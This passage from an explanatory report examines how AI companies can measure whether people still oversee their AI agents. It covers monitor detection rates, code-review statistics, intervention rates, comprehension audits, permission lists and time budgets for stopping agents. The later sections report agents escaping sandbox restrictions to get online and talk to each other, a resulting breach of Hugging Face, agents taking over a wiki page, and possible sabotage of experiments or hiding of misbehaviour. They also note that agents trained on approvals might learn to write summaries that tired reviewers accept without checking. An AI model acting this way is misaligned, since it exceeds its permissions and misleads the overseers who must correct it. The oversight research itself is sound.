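Neither finding gives the size of the drop in any company's detection rate. Monitors also read what an agent does, and a better monitor could make up for less informative reasoning. But the published figures would not show a drop. If a company changed its agent and the detection rate fell from 60% to 40% while the number of blocks and their precision stayed the same, bad actions would have risen by half and the number getting through would have more than doubled. In a hazard analysis, researchers at Oxford and the organisation SaferAI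 raise the related concern that a monitor may keep judging a new model by the old model's behaviour until somebody updates the monitor.

A company that publishes a monthly block rate should mark the dates when it changed the agent or the monitor. At Anthropic's rate, agents would make more than 30 million decisions each day the company waited to repeat its planted tests.

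## Signs of how closely people check the work

Monitoring figures describe what automated systems read. A company can also record how its people review the agents' work, including how long they spend on it, how often they correct an agent and how many comments they leave. These records are easier to collect than the results of planted tests, and they can change well before anyone finds a fault. But they only measure activity, and people can be active without paying much attention.

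### Time records and staff surveys

Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how researchers divide their time. An AI system would look at what is on a researcher's screen and sort it into categories. Some of these are ordinary research activities, such as designing experiments. Others cover directing AI agents, debugging their behaviour and reviewing what they produce. The company would report the mean and median share of time in each category. These can differ a lot. For example, if two people in a team of ten do all the reviewing, the median share of time spent on it is zero, even though the mean is not.

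Chan and colleagues treat time spent on oversight as a measure of how much oversight people perform, but it means little unless the volume of work is also known. Suppose a researcher reviews 20 changes a week in four hours, or 12 minutes each. A year later she spends six hours a week on reviews, but her agents now produce 80 changes, so each gets four and a half minutes. Her recorded review time would have risen by 50%, while the time per change would have fallen by more than 60%.

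The software also can't measure mental effort or thinking away from the computer, and a pull request can stay open on the screen while its reviewer is away. Some activities fit more than one category. A researcher who reads an agent's answer to write the next instruction is both reviewing and directing. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of time tracking as moderate, partly because of concerns about employees' privacy.

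Staff surveys are easier. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much time AI tools save them on each kind of task, including reviewing AI output, and how their daily work has changed. They suggest that higher productivity on oversight tasks could mean that oversight capacity is growing. But an engineer who says AI saves her five hours of reviewing a week may have a better tool, or she may have stopped reading the output.

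Survey answers can also drift over time. People may overestimate the benefit of a new tool, then underestimate it once they are used to the tool. If agents take over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. A company might get better answers by asking about one recent change, for example whether the reviewer ran the code, than by asking for general impressions.

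### Five kinds of evidence

Bodkin and colleagues propose five possible early signs of declining attention. Most would come from transcripts of people's work with agents.

| Evidence | What the company records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How concrete people's instructions are, and whether people keep them accurate as the work changes | An agent can write a detailed specification that nobody reads |
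| Interaction depth | How often people question an agent, ask for clarification or change its course | "Try again" is an interaction, but requires no understanding |
| Inspection | How often and how long people look at the agent's output | An open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading |
| Documentation | How complete and accurate the documents are, and how much people revise them | Agents can keep documents accurate without any person learning what is in them |
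| Review | How often people review code, how quickly, and what comments they leave | A reviewer can approve without reading, or paste in an AI system's comments |

In the invented case of the skipped files, the researcher typed a two-sentence request, asked nothing about the plan and didn't open the raw output. The first three kinds of evidence would have given some warning, but the last two would have shown no problem, since the summary matched the code and a colleague approved the change.

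Bodkin and colleagues don't set a level at which any of these measures becomes alarming. They say that a decline doesn't prove people understand the work poorly, and that stable figures aren't evidence of good understanding. They would use the figures to choose which work to examine in a comprehension audit, where the people responsible explain their work to auditors without AI help. The audit results could show whether the figures had predicted how well people understood the work. Nobody has tried most of these measures inside an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading company that publishes figures on whether its staff understand what its agents produce.

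### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues did collect the fifth kind of evidence, from open-source projects, where outsiders can see the code and the review comments. Their study covers 224 organisations. They included all public repositories from 179 prominent AI developers, and only the repositories about AI from 45 larger organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. To treat old and new changes equally, they counted only what happened within eight weeks of each pull request's creation.

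The merged changes fell into three groups. The first came from bulk accounts, the 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter. The other two groups split the remaining changes by whether they carried a trace of AI use, such as a label that a coding agent adds automatically. A change counted as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it. For the reviewed changes, the study also counted the comments people had attached to particular lines of code.

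| Changes | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% to 78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | no such changes | 71% | no such changes | 1.44 |
| Bulk accounts | 44% to 55% | 20% | 1.35 to 2.23 | 0.80 |

For changes without detected AI use, the review rate stayed near 80%, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier level. For changes with detected AI use, the comment rate was 36% of that earlier level. If a project had published only its review rate, readers would have seen almost no change.

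The review rates for the other two groups are hard to interpret. Changes with AI use had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower in the typical month, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by regular contributors instead of pull requests, so a few very busy projects may account for much of it. The review rate for bulk accounts fell to 20%, partly because newer repositories joined. It was about 40% in the repositories that were active throughout the study. In the later period, people commented on 3% to 7% of the bulk accounts' changes, compared with 20% to 26% of everyone else's. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone, so the low rates don't show how people treat AI-written code in particular.

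### Larger changes and hidden AI use

Comments per thousand lines can fall because people write fewer comments or because changes get longer. In the study's monthly figures, the average length of reviewed changes without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026. For these changes, comments per change fell 24%, from about 1.45 to 1.10, while comments per thousand lines fell 54%.

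The same calculation removes the difference between the two groups of ordinary changes. In June 2026, changes with detected AI use averaged about 1.11 comments each, almost the same as changes without it. The changes with detected AI use had fewer comments per line because they were longer, at about 770 lines.

Neither way of counting is clearly right. A reviewer who gives a 600-line change as many comments as a 370-line one is probably examining each line less closely. But the study included automatically generated files, and nobody needs to comment on thousands of lines of those. The fall of 24% is the more cautious figure, but even that might not mean reviewers are checking less carefully. The code may have improved, or an automated reviewer may have pointed out the small problems first.

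The number of lines grew faster than the number of comments on them. Excluding bulk accounts, people wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, on nearly five times as many lines. Some of the growth came from an increase in active repositories. But comments per thousand lines also fell in the 332 repositories active in every quarter, to 52% of the earlier level without detected AI use and 36% with it.

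Undetected AI use is a further problem. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the last quarter, but they call this a minimum. Some tools leave no trace by default, and a common way of merging code erases the traces that others leave. The group without detected AI use therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code. If half of that group were AI-written and had the same 71% review rate as the labelled AI changes, the human-written half would need a rate of 87% to produce the group's overall 79%. The real gap would then be 16 points instead of 8. Hidden AI use could also be one reason that comments fell in the supposedly human group.

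An AI company should be able to do better on this point, since it can log its own agents' work. Its staff may also review differently from open-source volunteers, so these percentages shouldn't replace a company's own measurements.

### What a comment can mean

Other research on open-source projects gives a mixed picture of how people treat agents' work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also reports more discussion and somewhat longer reviews for agents' changes, and suggests that reviewers may be more cautious with them. The extra review could also mean that the code had more problems.

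*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI system received no explicit review before being closed. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work. This is worrying because contributors with little ownership are likely to know the code least well.

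In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent rather than reviews, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. A rising number of comments might therefore mean that people are operating agents through the review page. Maintainers can also inspect a change carefully without leaving a comment.

Comment counts also vary with the choice of tool. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found an average of 1.31 human comments on each pull request from the coding agent Copilot and 0.05 on each from Codex. Perhaps Codex users settle more details with the agent before they open a pull request. Whatever the reason, a company that switched from Copilot to Codex could see its comment count fall sharply even if its staff checked the work as closely as before.

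### A company that doubled its output

Records from inside one company avoid some of these problems. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

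The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer read rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. People commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310, so the number without a human comment rose from about 61 to 245. The company was doing more detailed review than before, but about four times as many changes went without it.

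The figures for individual reviewers are similar. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had no time to review more pull requests carefully.

Human review became rarer as the total volume of changes grew, but reviewers weren't neglecting AI-written changes in particular. After the target was set, changes with an AI label got about 9% more human comments than unlabeled changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and were no less likely to get a human review.

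Merge rates and revert rates (how often changes are later undone) barely changed. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that the remaining review was good enough. The merge rate can stay high because reviewers have become more lenient, and a faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault. Reverts also come after the changes they undo, so when output is growing quickly, the company divides the reverts of earlier changes by a later, larger total, which lowers the revert rate.

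Review speed was misleading too. In 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit to merge, and this threshold fell in 2026. Among pull requests with a written human comment, it was still around 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the growth began. The overall figure fell because the company let more work skip careful review, partly through automatic approval, and not because careful review became faster.

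The company had generous AI budgets and many new repositories, so its output may have risen more than it would at most companies. AI companies have similar advantages, so the comparison is a reasonable warning, though the study covers ordinary software, not research.

### When people intervene less

People also leave a record when they step in while an agent is working. At OpenAI, they stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the figure may not apply to research whose results are hard to judge.

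OpenAI uses the intervention rate to show how much steering its agents still need. Each intervention shows that somebody was present, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the rate doesn't distinguish a person who understands the code from one who reacts only to results and failures. For example, a researcher who pastes in an error message and types "fix this" has intervened, even if they haven't read any of the code.

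A fall in the rate would be harder still to interpret. Imagine 100 tasks, 60 of which will go wrong unless someone corrects the agent. People correct 54 of them and miss six. A year later, people correct only 27 in every 100. There are two very different ways this could happen:

- The agents have improved, so only 30 tasks need correction. People are as attentive as before and miss three.
- The agents haven't improved, and 60 tasks still need correction. People are half as attentive and miss 33.

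The most direct way to tell these apart is to examine the 73 tasks in which nobody intervened. Three of them (4%) are faulty if the agents have improved, and 33 (45%) are faulty if people have become less attentive. Experts who thoroughly checked a random sample of 50 of these tasks would expect to find about two faulty ones in the first case and about 23 in the second. This check would be a small retrospective of the kind used to calculate an escape rate.

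The success rate could also help tell the two cases apart. It would rise from 94% to 97% in the first and fall to 67% in the second, if whoever judges success can recognise the faults people missed. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 at several levels of difficulty, which is consistent with agents getting better. But a classifier might well have counted the skipped-files change as a success, since the training run no longer stalled.

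A company can also measure the agents separately from the people by having each new agent attempt a fixed set of research tasks without help. If agents working alone fail as often as before, but people intervene half as often in similar daily work, better agents can't explain the drop in interventions. Planting faults in ordinary sessions would test the people more directly. Timing is a weaker clue. A sudden drop on the day the company adopts a new model suggests better agents, while a slow decline with the same model suggests that people are checking less. But people may also have learned to write clearer instructions or started delegating easier tasks.

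Both explanations can be true at once, because people who rarely find a fault tend to look less carefully. If better agents cut the number of tasks needing correction from 60 to 30, but people then catch only half of those, 15 tasks go wrong unnoticed, up from the original six.

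## Testing whether the responsible people understand the work

Review times, comments and interventions are only indirect evidence of whether people understand the work they approve. A company can test their understanding more directly by having them explain the work without AI help. This test is more necessary now that people can use AI tools to produce good work they don't understand. When people wrote their own code, they usually had to understand a program reasonably well to make it work.

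### Better output, weaker understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. According to Anthropic's summary, they recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but didn't know Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. They were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant, which would write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI, which they had known about beforehand.

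The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. A gap that large, about three quarters of a standard deviation, would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The widest gap was on debugging questions, which ask people to find errors in code and explain them. Reviewers of AI-written code need this skill more than most others.

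Scores varied with how people used the assistant. The four engineers who had it do everything averaged 39%, the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and the two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions. But the scores show that some people used AI and still learned the material.

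*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a coding agent, in which 54 computer science students were asked to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, while the others had a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines. Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code.

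The agent users built more accurate websites in less time but understood them less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. With the agent, weaker programmers handed in websites as accurate as those of stronger programmers, though they still understood less. A teacher or manager who saw only the websites couldn't have told which students understood their code.

Half of the questions tested recall of facts that an overseer could look up, such as which functions the code contained. Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on the type closest to oversight, which asked how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed. The overall gap is therefore weaker evidence about oversight than it seems.

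Both experiments involved short sessions with new material, so neither shows that experienced researchers lose understanding they already have. Survey results are mixed. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they worked with AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and had less control over its design. But they reported almost no change in how often they fixed bugs or solved hard problems on their own.

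Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who spend their days approving an agent's actions get less practice at looking for evidence and working out solutions. They come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. If the developer also trains the agent on people's approvals, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired reviewers accept. This goes further than Bainbridge's warning that plant operators lose their skills, because the machines they ran didn't learn from their mistakes.

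Nobody has measured the whole cycle, so this remains an argument. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a person using a search engine only has to judge a document, while an overseer has to follow a long plan as the agent carries it out. That makes the task harder, but people might still learn to do it. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, including regular practice without AI, would be sensible precautions either way. In Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, an early-career biologist describes limiting AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students.

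### A minimum level of understanding

If understanding can decline unnoticed, a company needs to decide how much is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Above it, a person has three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another:

- **Verification** is the ability to find errors in output that looks plausible. In the case of the skipped files, the reviewer might have asked how many files the new check rejected.
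- **Reconstruction** is the ability to work out what a system did and why, without an AI-written summary. Somebody would need it to trace the model's poor Thai back to that check.
- **Boundary awareness** is the ability to recognise when work should stop. The researcher might have seen that "damaged" was too vague an instruction and clarified it before the agent began.

People can meet the threshold without being able to do all the work by hand. A programmer, for example, can forget a language's syntax but has to be able to reason about what the program assumes and how it could fail.

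Lin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding without AI, because someone with access to an AI explanation may only be repeating it. A software engineer might explain a program's assumptions, diagnose a deliberately inserted bug, or trace the causes of a past incident. Handing every bug back to an agent is one sign that people have fallen below the threshold.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They reason that AI compensates for gaps in people's understanding during routine work, so the loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens. That would explain why a failure looks sudden, but understanding could have been declining steadily for months. They don't say where the threshold lies in any particular job, so a company would have to choose a standard and a way to apply it.

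### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues propose such a standard, along with consequences for failing to meet it. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors question people about a "contribution", which could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution might consist of hundreds of commits or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

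1. **Selection.** Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important, new or show signs of inattention.
2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, results and records of decisions, and plan their questions. They don't tell the contributors yet. If they find that the risk is low or that people clearly understood the work, they can stop here and write a short report, unless they chose the contribution at random.
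3. **Short notice.** The auditors announce the audit and hold the meeting too soon for people to fill serious gaps in their knowledge. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.
4. **Oral examination.** For up to about ninety minutes, contributors explain what they made, why they made it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They have to say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.
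5. **Grading.** The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A team passes if, for every important aspect, at least one contributor understands it well enough. A gap in a less critical part can earn a conditional pass with a deadline for closing it. A single critical gap is enough for a failure.
6. **Response.** After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution and the company pauses the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use. The pause ends when the team shows the auditors that it has fixed the problem.

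After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's authority to release its work and withdraws the affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in place until the board decides.

The audit differs from the other measures described so far because a company that commits to it decides in advance what happens after a failure.

### An audit of a training recipe

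Imagine that a team of three changes a company's training recipe, which sets the mix of text a model learns from at each stage. Agents tried 40 mixes on small models. The team adopted one that raises the share of mathematics from 10% to 40% for the last tenth of training, because it improved scores on a reasoning test by three points. The auditors might ask these questions:

| Topic | Understanding required | Sample question |
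|---|---|---|
| Design | Deep | Why add the mathematics at the end instead of throughout? |
| Implementation | Deep | What does the program do if it runs out of mathematics text? |
| Process | Deep | How did you choose one mix out of 40? |
| Key findings | Good familiarity | How much do scores differ between two runs of the same recipe? |
| Analysis of results | Good familiarity | Which other scores fell, and what did you do about it? |
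| Inside the model | Limited | None. The team doesn't have to explain why late mathematics helps |

Mara, who directed the agents, answers the implementation question. She says the program switches to ordinary web text when the mathematics runs out. An auditor asks to see where this happens. Mara opens the code and finds that the program instead goes back to the start of the mathematics. The small test runs were too short for this to matter, but the large model would read each document about five times. She doesn't know whether that would do harm, and neither of her colleagues knew about it.

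The team fails, even if it answers every design question perfectly, because Mara's answer contradicted the code on a central part of the change and nobody else could correct her. The team could have passed if a colleague had known about the repetition and tested its effects, because only one person needs to know. If the one person who knew had recently left the company, the team might have received a conditional pass, with a deadline for somebody else to learn that part.

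The audit is more useful before the large training run, when Mara's team could test the repetition on a small model in a few days. Once the run has started, the company would have to choose between an expensive delay and training a model with a recipe that nobody fully understands.

Bodkin and colleagues give two fictional examples, which an AI model drafted and they edited. In one, which resembles Mara's case, a team leader says that a program leaves unfinished experiments out of a ranking, but the code fills in their missing scores with typical values. The team's review records had all looked good, and the auditor discovered the leader's mistake only by asking a follow-up question.

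In the other example, an engineer notices a six-point swing in a test score, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first result but still passes, because they can describe the anomaly and its possible causes. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as an error of scientific judgement, which the auditors address with recommendations. It makes sense to separate errors of judgement from failures of understanding, since people might hide their mistakes if every mistake made them fail. But the distinction is hard to draw. The engineer believed that a normal second result made the first one unimportant, and another auditor could reasonably call that a failure to understand the evidence.

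### How many audits a company needs

No company could audit everything, so the result depends on how many contributions the auditors examine. Suppose that a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit. One chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. To find at least one failure with probability *P*, the company needs the chance that all of them pass to be no more than 1 − *P*:

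(1 − *f*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *P*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *f*), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the number of audits:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If 25% of contributions would fail, a 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 16.01 audits (−4.605 / −0.2877). Sixteen would fall just short, so the company needs 17.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
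|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest number. That would be enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding, their main concern. Detecting a 5% failure rate as reliably would take about five times as many audits.

The formula assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that failures are independent. It works well if they draw each contribution separately from the whole company's work, even when a few teams account for most of the failures. If they save time by auditing several contributions from the same team, the formula overstates their chance of finding a failure. Suppose 17 audits cover only four teams, and each team understands either all of its work or none of it. The 17 audits are then equivalent to four independent ones, and the chance of finding a failure is 68%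 instead of 99%.

The share of contributions that would fail an audit, *f*, may be lower than the share that people don't understand. If people don't understand 25% of contributions but auditors detect this in only half of those cases, *f* is 12.5% and the company needs 35 audits.

A single failure proves that at least one team couldn't adequately explain its work, but not that the problem is company-wide. Even if only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. Exactly one failure in 17 is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%. That result is about nine times as likely if the true rate is 5% as it is if the rate is 25%, so a company with one failure probably has less of a problem than the formula was designed to detect. If all 17 pass, the true rate could still be about 16%.

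These estimates don't apply to contributions that auditors chose because they looked risky. Auditing those contributions may find problems sooner, but their failure rate should be higher than the company's overall rate. Bodkin and colleagues therefore ask auditors to report them separately from the other contributions they audit.

### Whether the standard is fair

The standard leaves out whatever the field as a whole can't yet explain, such as how a model learns to reason, so a team can pass the test even though nobody fully understands neural networks. Mara's team failed on a question about an ordinary program, which she could have answered by reading the code.

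Another concern is that the audits could turn researchers into scapegoats for a system they can't control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that contributors are supposed to control their own work, and that the team shares responsibility for understanding it. They also want companies to keep the results out of performance reviews and to put a senior manager in charge of fixing a failure. Auditors should allow for nerves and for people speaking a second language, for instance by repeating an answer back to check they understood it.

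This reply is only partly convincing, because a company can give a team more work than anyone could understand. Lin and colleagues answer that case better by arguing that responsibility should follow people's ability to check the work and intervene. If a job makes this impossible, the company should change the job, narrow the person's role or move the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. After a failure, auditors should therefore find out how much time the team had to study the work. If Mara had been directing agents on ten such changes at once, teaching her about this one wouldn't prevent the next failure.

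### Cramming for the audit

People might study the work after hearing about the audit. The short notice limits this, and follow-up questions make rehearsed answers less useful. Auditors also look for notes and decisions from the time of the work to learn what people understood when they approved it.

Some cramming would make the company safer. If Mara spent two days studying the code before the meeting, she would probably discover the repeated mathematics. But nobody crams for contributions that aren't audited, so the company's estimated failure rate would be too low for them.

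Auditors should concentrate on recent work, because an engineer who understood a change in March might explain it badly in September. Forgetting matters if the company relies on that engineer to fix the system, but it doesn't show that the original approval was careless.

The prospect of an audit might also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. A company would benefit from the extra care even when its auditors found nothing.

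### Whether the auditors are good enough

An auditor who doesn't understand training recipes might accept Mara's first answer. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to have expert technical knowledge and to learn about the company much as new technical staff would. Auditors can use AI to prepare, but they have to be able to conduct the meeting and defend the grade from their own understanding. Otherwise, they would lack the same understanding they are supposed to test for. Few people outside the companies currently have this expertise.

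Two auditors can grade each meeting separately to check the auditing itself. Bodkin and colleagues suggest aiming for at least 90% agreement, but this target could be too easy to reach. If each auditor marked 5% of topics as inadequate at random, they would still agree about 90.5% of the time, because both would pass nearly everything. A statistic that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, would be more informative.

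A company could also test the auditors by asking a few researchers who had no part in a project to study it for a day and then pose as its contributors. If the auditors graded them as highly as the people who did the work, the audit would be measuring how well people prepare.

### What a trial would cost

In their October 2026 paper, Bodkin and colleagues acknowledged that there was no real-world experience with the audits, and they reported no pilot. They proposed a trial at one company with at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. The trial wouldn't pause any work. Two auditors would work full-time for three months, including two weeks of onboarding, and hold about two audits a week.

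They estimate that this would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. Each audit would take about 45 hours from auditors and seven from staff. At that rate, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take about 4,100 hours of auditors' time, or roughly two years of work for one person. A large AI company can afford this, though finding qualified auditors could be hard. The pauses could cost much more than the audits.

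A trial could show whether auditors agree, whether teams attend on time and how much work the audits involve. But if the auditors found few gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the audits might be too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the trial couldn't distinguish the two.

### Whether good explanations predict good oversight

The most serious doubt is whether people who explain their work well are also good at catching its faults. They may not be, because an audit gives them an hour or more to think about one contribution while an expert asks useful questions. An engineer who does well in an audit may still skim thirty changes on an ordinary afternoon.

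There is some indirect evidence that understanding helps. Balepur and colleagues asked students to add features to their websites without the agent, and those who understood their code better tended to do better. Students who had used the agent earlier did slightly better overall, apparently because they started with better websites. Among students whose first websites were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. However, adding a feature is a different task from finding a fault in somebody else's code.

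The licensing of nuclear operators suggests a more direct test. Operators in the United States need a federal licence, and the examination includes a written paper and an operating test. Examiners can introduce a fault on a simulator and watch what the candidate does. They know the right response, so they don't have to infer the candidate's ability from explanations alone.

Bodkin and colleagues mention the licensing of nuclear operators as an example of certified knowledge, but point out that engineers understand the principles behind a power plant much better than those behind an AI model. A nuclear licence also remains meaningful for years because a plant changes slowly, whereas an AI company's code changes every day. This is a good reason to examine people on particular pieces of work instead of giving them a general licence.

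A comprehension audit could still include a version of the operating test. After the oral examination, auditors could give the team a copy of its own work with one fault added and ask the team to find the fault without AI. This resembles the bug diagnosis that Lin and colleagues recommend. The auditors could then compare oral grades with fault-finding results across many teams. If teams that explained their work well also found more faults, the company could have more confidence in the oral grades.

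Twenty-two audits would be too few to settle this. If 8 of the 11 teams with the best explanations found their fault, and only 5 of the other 11 did, the difference could easily be due to chance.

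## Whether people can notice and stop a problem in time

A team can pass a comprehension audit and still be unable to stop its agents before they do damage. Oversight requires informed control as well as understanding, and that control needs its own measures. A company can list what its agents may do without asking permission, record how AI systems shape its biggest decisions, count the cases in which agents worked against the company, and time how long people take to notice and stop a problem.

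### What agents may do and who decides

A permission list is probably the easiest of these to produce. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the company lists the actions its AI systems may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models or opening sensitive data. For each action, it gives the default level of human approval required and any notable exceptions. A company that uses agents has to make these choices anyway, so most of the work is collecting them from different teams.

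A list of actions that need human approval doesn't show what happens in practice, because managers may grant exceptions freely and people may approve requests with little thought. The company can check its logs for both. Suppose a person has to approve every large training run, and agents started 200 of them last quarter. If 20 ran under an exception and people approved another 120 within ten seconds of the request, people gave real thought to at most 60 of the 200.

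The list also covers only what agents are permitted to do, and they may be able to do more. In May and June 2026, OpenAI ran training experiments in which many of the environments were set up without internet access or a way for agents to communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to get online and to communicate anyway. A permission list for those environments could have matched the policy exactly and still omitted what the agents were doing.

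Some decisions stay with people on paper but depend heavily on AI. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. That would be true if its leaders worked out every option themselves, and equally true if they picked from three options that a model had written. Chan and colleagues propose a survey that could tell these apart. Staff would fill it in whenever they made a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams, perhaps as part of the sign-off. It asks whether an AI system:

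- generated the options
- supplied the analysis
- drafted the memo
- made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged
- flagged a risk that changed the decision

It also asks how crucial the AI system was and what oversight people exercised over it.

The last item is on the list because AI involvement can improve a decision. The survey doesn't measure whether the decision was good. Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers may understate the AI system's role to protect their reputations, but a company could check some answers by comparing the final memo with the agent's draft.

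### Counting subversion incidents

A subversion incident is a real case in which an AI system acted to undermine the research process, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues propose that the company record what the system attempted in each incident, when, on which task and with how much autonomy. The record would also cover how people found out, how severe the incident was or could have been, and why it happened. The cause matters because a model that misread its instructions can look like one pursuing its own goal.

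Chan and colleagues interpret a rising number of incidents as a sign that the company needs more oversight. They also note that the count could be far too low, since an AI system may try to avoid detection. But this means that a company that gets better at detection will count more incidents even if its agents behave no worse. For example, if agents make 100 attempts in one quarter and the company detects 20% of them, it counts 20 incidents. If they make 60 attempts the next quarter and it detects 50%, it counts 30, even though attempts fell by 40%.

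As with block rates, using the same monitor for both periods removes most of this problem. OpenAI did something similar after the July breach of Hugging Face. It improved its monitor, then used it to review the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach. Severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common as the run went on. Because OpenAI used the same monitor for the whole run, better detection is unlikely to explain the rise. However, OpenAI had tuned the monitor on behaviour from the incident, so it may have detected later forms of the behaviour more easily than earlier ones.

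The total also depends on what counts as one incident and on what companies disclose. The breach followed weeks of unauthorised activity on OpenAI's own systems, which the company could count as one incident or several. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it. A public count would have missed that case however good OpenAI's detection was.

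How people found each incident, and how quickly, matters more for judging control than how many incidents there were. Ten incidents that monitors stopped within minutes are less worrying than one that another company had to report.

### The time budget

People have control over a problem only if they can end it before it does lasting harm, meaning harm that they can't undo by reverting a change or restoring a backup. This gives a simple condition:

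time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to lasting harm

Suppose an agent makes 45 decisions an hour and a monitor reads its work after 30 minutes. The agent has made about 22 decisions by then. If a person then takes 20 minutes to decide what to do and 10 minutes to stop the agent, it will have run for an hour and made 45 decisions. A researcher running four such agents would have 180 decisions to review.

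An hour is enough time to catch some problems but too long for others. In the invented example of the skipped files, the fault becomes expensive only when the next large training run begins, which might be three weeks away. An agent that deletes the only copy of a dataset does lasting harm in seconds, and only a check before the action can prevent it. A company therefore needs a separate time limit for each kind of action, and the permission list is a natural place to record it.

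An average response time, like an average detection time, can hide the slowest cases, so a company should report the share of responses that met the time budget. Detection time should be measured until a person who can order a stop learns of the problem. The measurement can easily end too early, such as at an alert that nobody reads or an observation by someone who has no power to act on it.

### How long people took in 2026

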